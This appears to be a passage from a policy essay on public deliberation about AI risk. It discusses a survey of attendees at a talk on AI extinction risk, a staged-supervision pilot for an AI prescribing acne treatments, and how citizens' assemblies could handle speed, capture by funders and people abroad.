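A public event is much easier to arrange than an assembly, but its results are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of attendees at a March 2026 talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions for 35 minutes and the audience's for 13.

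About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Between the surveys, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. People who knew little about the subject shifted the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

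The talk clearly persuaded some newcomers, but it can't show what the public would conclude after hearing the best arguments on each side. The moderator raised counterarguments, but no second expert defended the opposing view. The audience had also chosen to attend, like the people who filled the open meetings of "GM Nation?". Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares, one of whom gave the talk, acknowledge these limits.

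### Loosening control in stages

Some decisions about tolerance don't have to be made all at once. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision becomes lighter as more people use it:

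| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This arrangement lets people who disagree about the risk start with a small one and learn from the results, but the number of patients limits what they can learn. If the first 100 patients have no serious problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious problem, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

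That is probably good enough for acne creams, since most of their side effects are mild and patients can stop using them. For a drug that could kill, a regulator would want a much longer first stage. The regulator should tie each stage to results as well as patient numbers, so that a system that performs badly doesn't gain more freedom just because many people have used it.

Staged release suits harms that are frequent, visible and limited to people who have agreed to take part. It works less well for misuse, because the way trusted users behave doesn't show how criminals will behave. Anthropic's similar decision to give an early model only to organisations that defend computer systems had this limitation. A single failure in the first stage could also be catastrophic, and by then it could be too late to apply what was learned.

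### Speed, influence and people abroad

The most obvious objection to deliberation is that it is slow. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with version 5.2 after five months, while an assembly can easily take six months to organise and complete. Citizens could not examine each model, but they could set general rules in advance, such as how much extra weight to give large disasters or people who have not consented. Specialists would translate these rules into thresholds, evaluators would test each model, and a regulator would decide whether it passed. A permanent citizens' council, like the one the German-speaking region of Belgium has had since 2019, would remove the need to organise a new assembly each time. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days might be long enough for such a council to consider an unusual case.

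Whoever pays for an assembly can also sway its conclusions by influencing the question, the briefing material and the choice of experts. Choosing participants by lottery makes it harder for campaigners or companies to fill the assembly with their supporters, but it doesn't prevent a biased question. An independent board with members from opposing sides can set the question, and organisers can publish all the material. A government should also commit to answering the recommendations in public, since otherwise it can use an assembly to make a decision it has already taken look democratic.

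People in other countries are harder to include, as they have no equivalent of a Finnish town's right to refuse nuclear waste. For the 2021 climate summit, organisers assembled 100 people by drawing locations at random around the world, with densely populated places more likely to be drawn. In a group of that size matching the world's population, about 18 members would be Indian and four American. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States would have the most power over the decision but very few of the seats.

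That is arguably fair, but it also makes the American government unlikely to accept the group's verdict as binding. A global assembly could still publish the risks its members would not accept, and governments could require developers to respond. People abroad would then have a say, though not a veto, which is more than they had when Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable 5.
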